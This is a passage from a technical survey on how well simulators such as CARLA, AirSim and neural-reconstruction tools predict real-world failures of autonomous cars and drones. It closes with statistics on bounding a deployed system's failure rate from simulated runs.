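In the 2017 flights, Shah and colleagues measured the gap between the real quadrotor's path and AirSim's as a Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. The gap was 0.65 metres on the square and 1.47 metres on the circle.

The measure leaves out time. If the real drone flew exactly the same circle but one second behind, the distance would be zero, even though at 5 metres a second the two drones would always be about 5 metres apart. Shah and colleagues also plotted position against time, and the curves look close, but they gave no number for the lag. The lag matters as much as the path when a drone has to cross a road between two cars, because it must be in the right place at the right moment.

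The flights had no obstacles and no pass-or-fail rule, so they compared only motion, not verdicts. Under a rule such as "never within two metres of a person", a simulated clearance of 2 metres could be a real clearance of about half a metre if the real path can differ from the simulated one by 1.47 metres. A simulated pass would be evidence of a real pass only if the simulated clearance was about 3.5 metres or more. Even 3.5 metres is optimistic, because the 1.47-metre difference came from one pattern flown in mild wind and is not an upper limit.

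Shah and colleagues also compared real and simulated readings from the other sensors. At rest, the real gyroscope's readings had 2.7 times the variance of the simulated ones, a small difference for this kind of noise. They raised and lowered the barometer between the ground and 178 centimetres, and the two sets of readings followed similar curves, apart from a small rise that they put down to a temperature change AirSim did not simulate. The compass readings also matched when they turned the drone on the ground in four 90-degree steps.

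All of these good matches came from a drone that wasn't flying. The accelerometer also matched at rest, but stopped matching once the motors ran. A compass could have a similar problem that a bench comparison like this one would miss, because the current in the motor wires produces its own magnetic field.

### Seven crossings on a real track

Fremont and colleagues compared simulated and real verdicts for a full-size car. From their search for failures in the LGSVL simulator, they picked seven versions of a scenario in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing, and staged them at the real track in California. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running version 3.5 of the Apollo driving software, and the pedestrian was a dummy on a motor-driven platform. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the dummy.

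| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Track runs | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, failure | 2.23 | 4 | 2.06–6.19 | 2 |
| F2, failure | 1.91 | 4 | 1.58–3.24 | 3 |
| M1, marginal | 4.05 | 2 | 7.20–7.89 | 0 |
| M2, marginal | 4.78 | 5 | 3.40–14.38 | 0 |
| M3, marginal | 5.85 | 3 | 1.94–6.36 | 1 |
| S1, safe | 5.45 | 3 | 2.79–8.50 | 0 |
| S2, safe | 5.95 | 2 | 6.36–9.00 | 0 |

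On the track, 5 of the 8 runs (62.5%) of F1 and F2, the two cases that were unsafe in simulation, were also unsafe. Of the 15 runs of the five cases that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe. The paper's summary describes these figures as percentages of cases, but they are percentages of track runs.

With so few runs, the true rates could be very different from the observed ones. The 95% interval is about 24% to 91% for the 5 in 8 and 68% to 99.8% for the 14 in 15. The real uncertainty is even greater, because the eight runs are repeats of only two cases. The robustly safe cases S1 and S2 produced no unsafe runs, but five passes out of five are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

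The simulator's verdicts did help predict what happened on the track, though. If they were unrelated to the track results, a split as uneven as 5 failures in 8 runs judged unsafe against 1 in 15 judged safe would occur less than 1% of the time. Choosing tests in simulation also saved track time. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs. If the real failure rate over the whole range of crossings were 2%, as in simulation, eight randomly chosen runs would have had only a 15% chance of including any failure.

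The lenient error occurred in the first run of M3. The car passed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but 1.94 metres from the dummy on the track, which Fremont and colleagues call a very near miss. A stricter limit in the simulator would not have worked here, because it would have to be above 5.85 metres to catch this run, and six of the seven cases would then count as failures.

Some of the mismatch arose on the track, where a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended because the platform could not start it automatically after a set delay. To separate this from the simulator's own errors, Fremont and colleagues extracted the dummy's actual timing and movement from the logs of four track runs and simulated each run five times. The real and simulated paths still differed by 0.9 to 1.4 on a measure that averages the mismatch over the whole drive, where 1 means roughly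 a metre at every point. The repeated simulations differed from each other by only 0.17 to 0.37, so the simulator's randomness explains only a small part of the gap.

The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model the effect of a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues also list errors in the real car's GPS position, a sparser lidar point cloud in simulation, and differences between the computers running Apollo in the two settings. They didn't measure how much each contributed.

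The six unsafe track runs were traced to three kinds of mistake. In four runs, Apollo's planner switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going ahead. In one, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the last, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and hit it. A simulator can reproduce the first two kinds of mistake without perfect sensors, because they are decisions. The missed detection depends on what the lidar returned from a real dummy, and a clean simulated point cloud might never trigger it. The diagnosis covers only the track runs, so a case that failed both in simulation and on the track may have failed for different reasons.

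### Small cars and their simulated twins

Small cars make it affordable to run hundreds of comparisons. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) used a 1:16 scale car called Donkey Car and a simulated copy of it in the Unity engine. The track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, and the car drove at up to 5 km/h. Three neural networks had to keep it on the track using only camera images. While the car drove, the researchers distorted the images with 19 effects, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, at five strengths each.

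That makes 285 combinations of network and distortion, each tested for one lap in simulation and one in reality. The researchers scored each lap from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for leaving the track for good in the first sector. The score was the same in both settings in 165 cases (58%), worse in reality in 76 (27%) and worse in simulation in 44 (15%). Of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed, the real car failed 25 (29%).

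In the 58% agreement rate, two laps count as a mismatch if both ended off the track but in different sectors, so agreement on pass or fail alone could be higher. The researchers also trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the simulated and real cars did not run identical software. Some of the 25 hidden failures may come from that difference, or from chance, since each lap ran only once.

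The simulator understated the effect of blur, but it overstated the effect of deliberate attacks, which used patterns computed to make the networks steer wrongly. The networks did worse in simulation in 16 of 36 such tests and worse in reality in none. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the clean, predictable pixels of a simulated image are easier to exploit than those of a noisy photograph.

They also found a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat with the real car. They measured how uncertain each network was during the simulated lap by switching off random parts of it and seeing how much its steering varied. Repeating only the 42 least certain of the 86 passes would have found 21 of the 25 real failures.

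### Which part of the gap causes the failures?

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a similar small car to separate the effects of appearance and sensing from those of vehicle dynamics. They tested two driving programs. One was a single network that turned camera images into steering, trained on about 180,000 real images from one room. The other was a modular program that found obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it.

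Each program drove in four set-ups. In the first, everything was simulated. In the second, a real car drove around the room, but the software saw only simulated sensor data. In the third, known as mixed reality, the software received the real car's sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The last was fully real. The table gives the number of failed runs, meaning that the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

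| Program and course | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, hard course in the training room | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, same course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On an easier course in the training room, both programs passed every run in every set-up.

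The simulator underestimated how well the single network would drive in the training room and overestimated how well it would drive in the unfamiliar one. The rendered training room probably looked too unlike the photographs the network had learned from. In the unfamiliar room, the real car drove off the track because the surroundings were new to it, and the researchers think the simulator's unchanging visuals hid this problem. Because the simulator erred in opposite directions in the two rooms, no single correction factor can fix its results.

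When the modular program's planner received the exact positions of the obstacles instead of relying on perception, the real and simulated cars both passed all eight runs, and the average difference between their paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The real car's four earlier failures therefore came from the depth sensor or the software that interpreted its data. The simulated sensor's data was too clean to cause them.

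The number of runs is again small. If the modular program had the same true failure rate in simulation and in reality, a difference as large as 0 in 8 against 4 in 8 would occur about one time in 13. The evidence for the result with the single network in the training room is much stronger.

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that perception errors matter more than errors in the car's movement. That is well supported for this car, which drove at well under walking pace with its tyres nowhere near their limits. However, the simulated car's turning circle had a radius of about 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. That difference matters little on a wide open floor but would matter in a parking garage. The throttle results are harder to use, because in them the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one in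 the same test even though its average speed was 70% lower.

The comparison also leaves out timing. To keep it fair, the researchers ran the driving software on the same workstation in every set-up and sent commands to the car by radio. That was the right way to isolate perception, but a car with a slow onboard computer would have shown a further gap between simulation and reality.

### How accurate does the vehicle model have to be?

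Dynamics matter much more at 267 km/h. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, from the Technical University of Munich, tests how the vehicle model affects how well a motion controller, the program that keeps a car on its planned path, appears to perform. The real data come from one lap by a driverless race car at Monza in June 2023. The researchers ran the same controller in their own simulator, with the same settings and planned path, and changed only the model of the car.

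The comparison covered eight models, with 30 simulated laps each, and measured the car's largest distance from its path on each lap. The most detailed model differed from the real car by about 0.1 metres on average. Models with simplified tyres, or with each pair of wheels merged into one, were off by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, more than 40% of the real value.

All but one of the models tended to make the controller look better than it was on the real track. The exception had 10% less tyre grip. When the researchers raised the cornering speeds towards the car's limit, that change in grip had more than 18 times as much effect as any of the simplifications to the car model. An engineer with limited time would do better to measure the tyres than to model the suspension in detail.

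Grip also matters at city speeds when the stopping margin is small. With 10% less grip, the car in the braking example needs 15.3 metres to stop instead of 13.8, so it is still moving at about 7 km/h when it hits the pedestrian 15 metres ahead. If nobody lowers the friction for a rainy test in CARLA, the simulated grip is too high, probably by more than 10%, which makes the test too lenient.

Most simplifications mattered less as the car slowed down, but the effect of leaving out the delay in the steering and brakes did not shrink. The Munich researchers therefore recommend that closed-loop simulations include at least a simple model of these delays.

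The detailed model's close match to the recorded drive is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because the researchers lacked data on the tyres and suspension and adjusted those values until the simulated drive resembled the recording. A fair test would use a lap that had played no part in this tuning. The real data also come from a single lap, which may have included a gust of wind or a dirty patch of asphalt.

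### Comparisons that use CARLA

The studies so far used other simulators. *R-CARLA* compares simulated and real laps by small race cars on three tracks. Simulating the whole driving system, including its sensors, reduced the difference in lap time between the real and simulated cars by 69%, 92% and 87%, compared with a simulation without the whole system. It also brought the average sideways error 0.14 metres closer to the real value. This suggests that a real car is slower and less precise partly because its software has to work from imperfect sensor data, and that a test which gives the controller perfect positions overstates its performance. However, lap times are not safety verdicts, and R-CARLA replaces CARLA's own vehicle model with a better one, so the result is weak evidence about the standard CARLA car.

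Another way to deal with the vehicle model is to replace it with a real car. *From Code to Road* (2026) does this by putting a car on a test bench and connecting it to CARLA. The software still drives through CARLA's streets, but the steering and brakes are real. Timing remains a source of mismatch. The paper lists several causes, including delays in the car's internal network, the order in which the computer schedules its tasks, and small delays that add up around the loop. A tester can measure all of these on the bench, where they are easier to isolate than in traffic.

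To compare driving in CARLA with driving on a real road, testers need a simulated copy of that road. *DrivIng* (2026) provides a CARLA copy of an 18-kilometre real route, with more than 1,200 hand-made buildings and 10,000 traffic signs. It also includes recordings of the real traffic, which the simulator can replay by placing a similar vehicle wherever a real one was at each moment. A team could run its own driving software on the real route and in CARLA, then compare the results. In the frame-by-frame replay, however, the other vehicles follow their recorded positions and don't react to the vehicle being tested.

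These direct comparisons hardly test whether simulated road users behave like real ones. Fremont and colleagues used a dummy on a rail, and the small cars drove among fixed obstacles or on an empty track. A real pedestrian may step back or speed up when the car inches forward. Studies of simulated traffic usually compare it with recordings of real traffic, which shows whether the simulated cars drive at plausible speeds and distances, but not how a particular driver would have reacted to a mistake by the software being tested.

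### Policies that learned in simulation and worked in reality

The strongest evidence for simulators comes from training. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, mostly at the University of Zurich, published results for Swift, a racing drone whose control network was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Swift raced three human champions through a course of seven gates, using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

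Some driving networks trained with CARLA have also worked on real vehicles. In 2018, Matthias Müller and colleagues trained a network in CARLA that drove a one-fifth-scale robotic truck outdoors without further training. A year later, Błażej Osiński and colleagues used CARLA to train a network that controlled a full-size car.

These projects faced the same gap between simulation and reality that spoils test results, and they used a few methods to bridge it. One is to keep the simulator's weaknesses out of the network's input. In Müller's system, a separate program first divided each image into road and not-road. Instead of the rendered image, the driving network worked from that simplified map, which looks much the same in CARLA and on a street. The network chose points to steer towards, and an ordinary controller on the truck handled the steering and throttle.

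Another method is to randomise the simulation. In 2019 Antonio Loquercio and colleagues trained a drone to find racing gates by randomly changing the lighting, the background and the look of the gates during simulated training. After training on thousands of varied scenes, a network may handle the real world as another variation. The same method works for physics. If a drone is trained with simulated masses between 0.9 and 1.1 kilograms and the real drone weighs 1.04, no single simulation has to match it exactly.

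Kaufmann's team corrected their simulator with real data. They flew the drone, recorded where its movements and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulator's predictions, and fitted models of those differences. They added these models to the simulator and continued the training there. The corrections needed only a small amount of flying because the task was so narrow, with one known course, no bystanders and no unexpected obstacles.

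Successful transfer shows that a simulator is good enough to teach a skill, but a test simulator has to predict when the skill will fail. Swift beat champions but lost ten races, hitting its opponent in four of them and a gate in another four, so it crashed out of about a third of its races. That is an excellent record for a racing team but would be a disaster for a drone flying above a crowd. Published successes also leave out the networks that learned in simulation and never worked outside it.

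Testers can run a simulated test over the whole range of values that the real vehicle might have, rather than only the best guess for each, and count it as a pass only if the software passes throughout. For example, suppose that a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 15 metres away. The real car brakes at between 6.3 and 7.7 m/s², and its computer adds a delay of up to 0.3 seconds, so its stopping distance is anywhere from 12.5 to 19.5 metres. A single run at 7 m/s² with no delay would be a pass, but the full range includes both passes and failures, so the verdict for the real car is still unknown.

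Varying the uncertain values also shows which to measure first. Uncertainty about the brakes alone produces a spread of 2.8 metres, while uncertainty about the delay alone produces 4.2, so an afternoon spent timing the car's computer would help more than an afternoon spent testing the brakes. This method covers only the errors that someone thought to include. For example, varying the noise of AirSim's accelerometer over the values in its datasheet would not have accounted for the vibration of a real drone in flight.

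## Can images learned from real recordings close the gap?

Learned images can make a simulated camera's view much more like a real one, but they don't change how the car moves, how long its software takes to respond or how other people react. Better images are still worth having, since Lambertenghi and colleagues, in experiments with small cars, attributed more of the mismatch between simulation and reality to perception than to motion.

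Two techniques that learn from real recordings now connect to CARLA. Neural reconstruction turns a recording of a real drive into a 3D scene that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. Generative style transfer alters simulated video to look like real camera footage. Other simulators use only learned images, without a game engine.

### From a recorded drive to a 3D scene

NVIDIA's reconstruction system, NuRec, takes in camera images, lidar points, the recording car's position at each moment, and boxes marking the other road users. It represents the street as millions of Gaussians, which are soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, size, rotation, opacity and colour. To draw a pixel, the computer follows a line out from the camera and mixes the blobs it meets, from front to back:

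colour = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here c is a blob's colour and α is its opacity where the line crosses it. If the line meets a red blob with an opacity of 0.6 and then a grey one with 0.9, the pixel is 60% red and 36% grey, and the remaining 4% comes from whatever lies behind.

The system first places blobs in rough positions, for example at the lidar points. It then repeatedly draws the scene from the recorded camera positions, compares the result with the real photographs, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference.

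NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, written with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, explains that NuRec keeps the road, the background, vehicles and pedestrians in separate layers, so testers can move or delete a recorded car. By default, every road user repeats its recorded movements. NuRec can render both camera images and lidar points from the finished scene.

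CARLA 0.9.16 supplies the map and the road users, and NuRec, a separate program, returns the images. According to CARLA's instructions, users can download about 200 gigabytes of ready-made scenes. The example scripts replay recorded drives. For a closed-loop test, the tester also has to connect the driving software and request each image for the car's current position.

NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) reports that the standard method takes about 75 minutes to reconstruct a scene. It introduces a network that predicts the blobs directly in about 1.5 seconds, which cuts the time for 140 scenes from 175 hours to 3.5 minutes.

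### How far the car can stray from the recorded path

A recording contains only what the cameras saw along one path. If the simulated car moves sideways from that path, its cameras would show surfaces that the recording cameras never saw, or saw only at a shallow angle, and the blobs there may be wrong or missing.

*Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* (2024) measured image quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares two images pixel by pixel and is higher when they match better. When the camera shifted moderately from the recorded views, the ratio fell by 23–25%. One method's ratio fell from 21.51 to 16.39 decibels, so its squared pixel error more than tripled. When the camera also turned, ratios fell below 15 decibels.

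The methods have improved since then, but their images still get worse farther from the recorded path. *WildCity* (2026) compared views 1, 3 and 5 metres from the path, and every method it tested did worse at each greater distance. Typical faults were blurred structures, broken road surfaces and fragments floating in the air. According to *Argus* (2026), this is why AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator for reconstructed scenes, keeps the car within 4 metres of the recorded path. That leaves room for one lane change, but not for a turn into a side street that the recording car passed.

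Developers are working to widen this corridor. NVIDIA and Li Auto constrain the road surface to be nearly flat, which visibly improves views from 3 metres to the left. Li Auto also trains its scenes on artificial off-path views and uses a generative model to fill in vehicles and pedestrians that the cameras captured only partly.

These repairs don't always help the software being tested. NVIDIA's Harmonizer removes visible faults and adds shadows under inserted objects, which a person glancing at the image would probably consider an improvement. But NVIDIA warns that it usually lowers measured image quality and makes perception software perform worse. Retraining it on at least 3,000 pairs of images from the user's own cameras can solve the problem.

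Other vehicles have the same weakness as the street. If the recording car always stayed behind a van, the reconstruction lacks the van's front, and a test in which the van turns around would show a hollow or smeared shape. Such faults can disturb the software that plans the tested car's path, so *RECAST* (2026) generates complete vehicles from the recorded images.

### Repainting CARLA's video

Cosmos Transfer, also from NVIDIA, starts from simulated video instead of a real recording. According to CARLA's *AI Rendering*, users can turn one CARLA sequence into many realistic variations with text prompts. MattRoweEAIF lists changes to architecture, vehicles, weather and lighting among the options.

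*Zero-shot Synthetic Video Realism Enhancement via Structure-aware Denoising* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes Cosmos-Transfer1, a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from video. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt and three maps of the simulated scene. The maps give the distance of each point, the outlines of objects and their edges. The output is a new video with the same layout as the simulated scene.

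The maps describe shape but not colour, so they don't specify whether a traffic light is red, and the model may generate the wrong colour. On CARLA video, Wang and colleagues found that Cosmos-Transfer1 frequently gave lights the wrong colour and garbled road signs. In a safety test, if CARLA records a red light but the repainted image shows a green one, the car could fail even though it responded correctly to the image its camera received.

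Wang and colleagues addressed this by first running the process backwards, which turned the simulated video into noise that still carried traces of its content. They then started the repainting from that noise. On their 900 CARLA clips, small objects such as lights and signs kept their appearance better, and overall realism stayed about the same.

They also found a trade-off between realism and accuracy. When they made the model follow the text prompt more strongly, GPT-4o judged its images more realistic in 57.8% of comparisons, up from 31.9%, but its score for preserving small objects fell from 0.562 to 0.526.

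Other researchers disagree about how well such generators preserve a scene. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) reports, from a visual check of example videos, that Cosmos-Transfer1 preserved the structure of CARLA collision scenes. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that in preliminary experiments such generators, including Cosmos-type ones, did not preserve a scene's meaning. Both findings may be right, since a generator can preserve a street's layout but make a sign unreadable, though the second finding matters more for testing.

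Repainted video has a clearer benefit as training data. *NeuralSRender* (2026) used a different video model to restyle CARLA scenes, then trained one set of networks on the restyled video and another on the original. Both sets were tested on real images they had not seen. Average precision for detecting objects was 40.6 after training on the restyled video and 35.1 after training on the original, counting a detection as correct if it overlapped the object by at least half. For labelling every pixel, the average overlap between predicted and true areas was 40.8% with the restyled video and 32.4% with the original.

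This is a substantial gain, but it doesn't show that a network fails in the same scenes whether the images are repainted or real, which is what a tester needs. Cosmos-Transfer1 also generates video in blocks of 121 frames, about four seconds at 30 frames a second. If a car brakes halfway through a block, the rest of the block can't change in response, so this version suits training and open-loop tests better than closed-loop ones.

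### Simulators without a game engine

AlpaSim coordinates separate programs that draw the images, drive the car, compute its motion and move the traffic. NuRec draws the images by default. HUGSIM, the simulator used in the VLG-Drive tests, came out of university research.

Developers can use these simulators to test software built for real cameras without first adapting it to computer graphics. *Lao Siji* (2026) ran the released network from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, unchanged in AlpaSim, HUGSIM and a third simulator, Odyssey. Because openpilot takes no route as input, the researchers passed it each navigation command as a request to turn.

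The scenes are short. Those in AlpaSim's 2026 challenge last about 20 seconds on one track and 5.5 seconds on the other, so a test can cover a merge or a crossing but not four minutes of city driving.

A world model generates the images without a finished 3D scene. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that starts from a single real image, a text prompt, and a simple moving diagram with lane lines and boxes for the road users. At each step, the simulator updates the diagram to show what the car did, and the model generates the next few frames from the diagram and its memory of recent frames. NVIDIA trained it on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries.

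Because OmniDreams has learned what streets generally look like, it can generate views that no camera recorded. Close to the recorded path, its video was about as realistic as NuRec's. Farther away, NuRec's quality fell sharply, while OmniDreams' stayed much steadier. But OmniDreams' video becomes less realistic as a drive goes on. In generated 20-second drives, its Fréchet video distance, a measure of how much a set of videos differs from real ones, rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five.

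Waymo (2026) has built a world model that generates lidar data as well as camera images. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the car's actions, the layout of the street, or the weather and time of day. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant, all of which its cars are unlikely to record on the road. The announcement gives no measurements of how closely the results match reality.

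GAIA-1 and GAIA-2 are world models made by the British self-driving company Wayve. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, they offer control over the weather, other road users and the car's own motion, but generate video offline rather than in a loop with driving software.

### Do cars drive the same way on learned images?

The most direct test is to drive a real car down a street and then run the same software in a reconstruction of it. Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, did this on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. They rebuilt the road and its parked cars in CARLA and trained Gaussians on the recorded images. A network steered a Volkswagen Passat from its front camera at a fixed 20 km/h, three times on the real street and three times with each kind of simulated image:

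| | Real street | Gaussian images | Plain CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of route driven | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Share of positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | – |
| Average steering jitter (rad/s) | 1.17 | 0.87 | – |

With plain CARLA images, the car left the road twice and crashed into a parked car once. These were false alarms, since the real car had no trouble. They disappeared with the Gaussian images, but there were only three runs with each kind of image, and a difference this large would occur by chance one time in ten.

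The simulated car still didn't drive like the real one. It was outside the corridor in two thirds of the recorded positions, by an average of about half a metre in those positions, and it steered more smoothly. The simulated and real results agree if the test is to finish the street, but if the test is to stay in the corridor, the real car passes and the simulated one fails. The street also had no moving traffic, because Jannussi and colleagues have not yet added moving objects.

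NVIDIA's tests are much larger but compare simulators with each other. *Instant NuRec* ran five versions of driving software through 140 scenes, six times each, and they ranked in the same order by collisions and departures from the road with fast and slow reconstructions. NVIDIA also ran an object detector on images rendered from new viewpoints and compared its precision and recall with those on real camera images. The detector's results on the fast reconstructions were close to those on the slow ones.

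*NVIDIA OmniDreams* repeated the ranking test with four driving programs on 501 scenes and again found the same order in the world model as in NuRec. NVIDIA overstates this result by calling it direct evidence that the world model is a faithful proxy for the real world, because the test compared the world model with NuRec rather than with real driving. The order of three of the programs was also easy to predict, since they were the same network with four, two and one cameras.

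Simulators can also agree on a ranking but differ on failure rates. If one simulator gives two programs crash rates of 2% and 4%, and another gives 6% and 9%, the ranking is the same. A developer could use either simulator to choose between the programs, but not to determine whether the better one is safe enough.

Another problem is that the OmniDreams test counted a collision or a departure from the road only if the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path. This is a reasonable way to exclude poor images from NuRec, but the test would not have recorded a crash if a program had swerved 5 metres off the path and hit a wall.

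### Where exactly is the wall?

In CARLA, a wall has a surface at a known position, but a reconstructed wall is a cloud of translucent blobs. A collision test therefore needs a second description of the street, such as a surface extracted from the blobs or a CARLA map. If that description doesn't match the images, the software may steer past a kerb in the image and still hit the corresponding kerb in the second description.

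The errors can be large compared with the margins in a safety test. On Waymo's public recordings, *Instant NuRec*'s distance estimates were off by 7.6% on average, or about 1.5 metres at a distance of 20 metres, even after NVIDIA rescaled each image to fit the lidar. Slower methods that fit each scene to its lidar data should do better. In the Munich street, the simulated and real road areas overlapped by 85%, but the areas covered by parked cars overlapped by only 58%.

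Bulat and colleagues needed much greater accuracy for their tests of narrowing gaps, in which the threshold between passable and blocked was a width of 2.30 metres. Their CARLA pipeline builds each gap to within 5 millimetres. They call simulators based on neural rendering a natural next step, but consider certifying the geometry of such simulators an open problem.

Objects can also disappear or exist only in the images. By default, NuRec's lidar filter discards any ray whose total opacity is below 0.8, which removes floating fragments. It also discards a ray that meets only one blob with an opacity of 0.6, perhaps part of a thin pole against the sky.

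OmniDreams can have the opposite problem. NVIDIA made a version that keeps an unusual object, such as an animal, moving plausibly through the video even when the diagram has no box for it. This is useful for checking whether software slows down. But without a box, the simulator has no exact position for the animal, so it can't reliably determine whether the car hit it.

The other drawback is computing time. On one GB300, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, OmniDreams produces 68 frames a second for one camera but only 12 for four. A 20-second test with four cameras at 30 frames a second takes about 50 seconds for the images alone. Running 1,000 such tests ten times each would take the chip nearly six days. Bulat and colleagues also judged that neural rendering needs too much computation for the repeated runs in their method.

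### Motion, delays and other people

These techniques address appearance and, where they also produce lidar data, part of the sensor physics. A separate program controls the car's motion. Li Auto's engineers use a controller that keeps the simulated car within 0.2 metres of its planned path sideways and 0.5 metres lengthways, so that differences between runs come from perception and planning. The method suits that purpose, but because the simulated car always carries out its plan, engineers can't use these tests to find plans that would make a real car skid. The permitted 0.5 metres is also a large part of the 1.2 metres by which the car in the braking example missed the pedestrian.

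A tester can combine learned images with a better model of the car. *CARLA-GS* (2026) uses CARLA to compute how a vehicle would follow a planned path, then draws the result with Gaussians. The motion is therefore only as accurate as CARLA's vehicle model, which is weak near the limit of grip.

World models can make the timing less realistic. With four cameras, OmniDreams generates 16 frames (533 milliseconds of video) at once, so AlpaSim has to fix the car's path for that whole period beforehand. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7.4 metres before it can act on anything new. A real system that responds in 0.2 seconds would look much slower than it is, so the simulator's delay, rather than the driving system, might cause a crash in an emergency-braking test.

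Most reconstructed traffic doesn't react to the car being tested. In the AlpaSim challenge track that *Lao Siji* used, the other road users repeated their recorded movements. This probably distorts the crash counts. In a test of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 driving network on 574 reconstructed scenes, 6.9% ended in a collision, and 5.3 of those 6.9 percentage points were rear collisions. If the cars behind were replaying a recording, they would have driven into the tested car whenever it braked earlier than the original car did.

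Li Auto mostly replays recorded traffic too, because it makes tests easier to repeat, but uses reactive drivers for situations such as cut-ins and emergency braking. *Apollo World* (2026) uses reactive traffic throughout and generates images to match the road users' changing positions. How closely their reactions resemble those of real people depends on the traffic model, not on image quality.

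## What can simulated runs prove about a deployed system's failure rate?

A long series of simulated runs without a failure puts a firm upper limit on how often the software fails in that simulator. The limit for the real vehicle is much looser because it has to allow for every difference between the simulator and the real world. The uncertainty these differences add is usually far larger than the failure rate a developer hopes to prove.

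### What 3,000 clean runs prove

If software fails with probability q in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 0.1%, 3,000 clean runs would happen 5% of the time. A tester who sees 3,000 clean runs can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that q is below about 0.1%. After n clean runs, the upper limit on q at the same confidence is about 3/n.

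Any failures raise the limit on the failure rate. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives the general formula, in which the limit is the largest failure rate that would produce the observed number of failures, or fewer, at least 5% of the time. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

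The same arithmetic explains why road testing is so slow. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applies it to traffic deaths. US traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes more than 11 billion miles, according to Zhong and colleagues.

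The largest operator can now drive these distances. Waymo passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). But a company needs evidence of safety before it puts a large fleet on the road.

Vincent and colleagues' limit holds only if the simulator reproduces reality exactly and the runs are independent, and they accept that neither condition is ever fully met. Independence is easy to lose. For example, if a tester runs 300 scenarios ten times each and failures depend mostly on the scenario, the 3,000 runs give little more information than 300 independent runs would, so the limit is closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

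The limit also doesn't hold if developers keep changing the software until it passes. A version that fails in 0.1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If a team tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. Under a correction given by Vincent and colleagues, the team needs about 6,000 failure-free runs of each version, instead of 3,000, to claim a limit of 0.1% for the best of the 20.

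### From the simulated rate to the real one

A simulated failure rate depends on the mix of situations the testers chose. Suppose driving software fails in 2% of left turns across traffic and never fails elsewhere. If such turns make up 0.5% of the simulated runs, the simulated failure rate is 0.01%. If they make up 5% of real trips, the real rate is 0.1%, ten times higher, even if the simulator models every turn perfectly.

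The real and simulated rates can also differ because the vehicle responds differently in the same situation. Let r(x) be the share of real runs that involve situation x, and s(x) its share of simulated runs. Let F(x) be the chance that the software fails in that situation in reality, and G(x) the chance that it fails there in simulation. Then:

real rate − simulated rate = Σ [r(x) − s(x)] F(x) + Σ s(x) [F(x) − G(x)]

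The first sum comes from the mix of situations. Since F(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the software always fails in the situations that the simulator shows too rarely and never fails in the others. It then equals the total shortfall in those situations, which is known as the total variation distance:

½ Σ |r(x) − s(x)|

A system's real failure rate is at most its simulated rate plus the mismatch in situations and the average mismatch in response. The first mismatch is the difference between the real and simulated mixes of situations. If it rains in 20% of real trips and 10% of simulated ones, and the mix is otherwise the same, this mismatch is 10 percentage points. The second is the difference between the system's real and simulated chances of failing in the same situation, averaged over the simulated situations.

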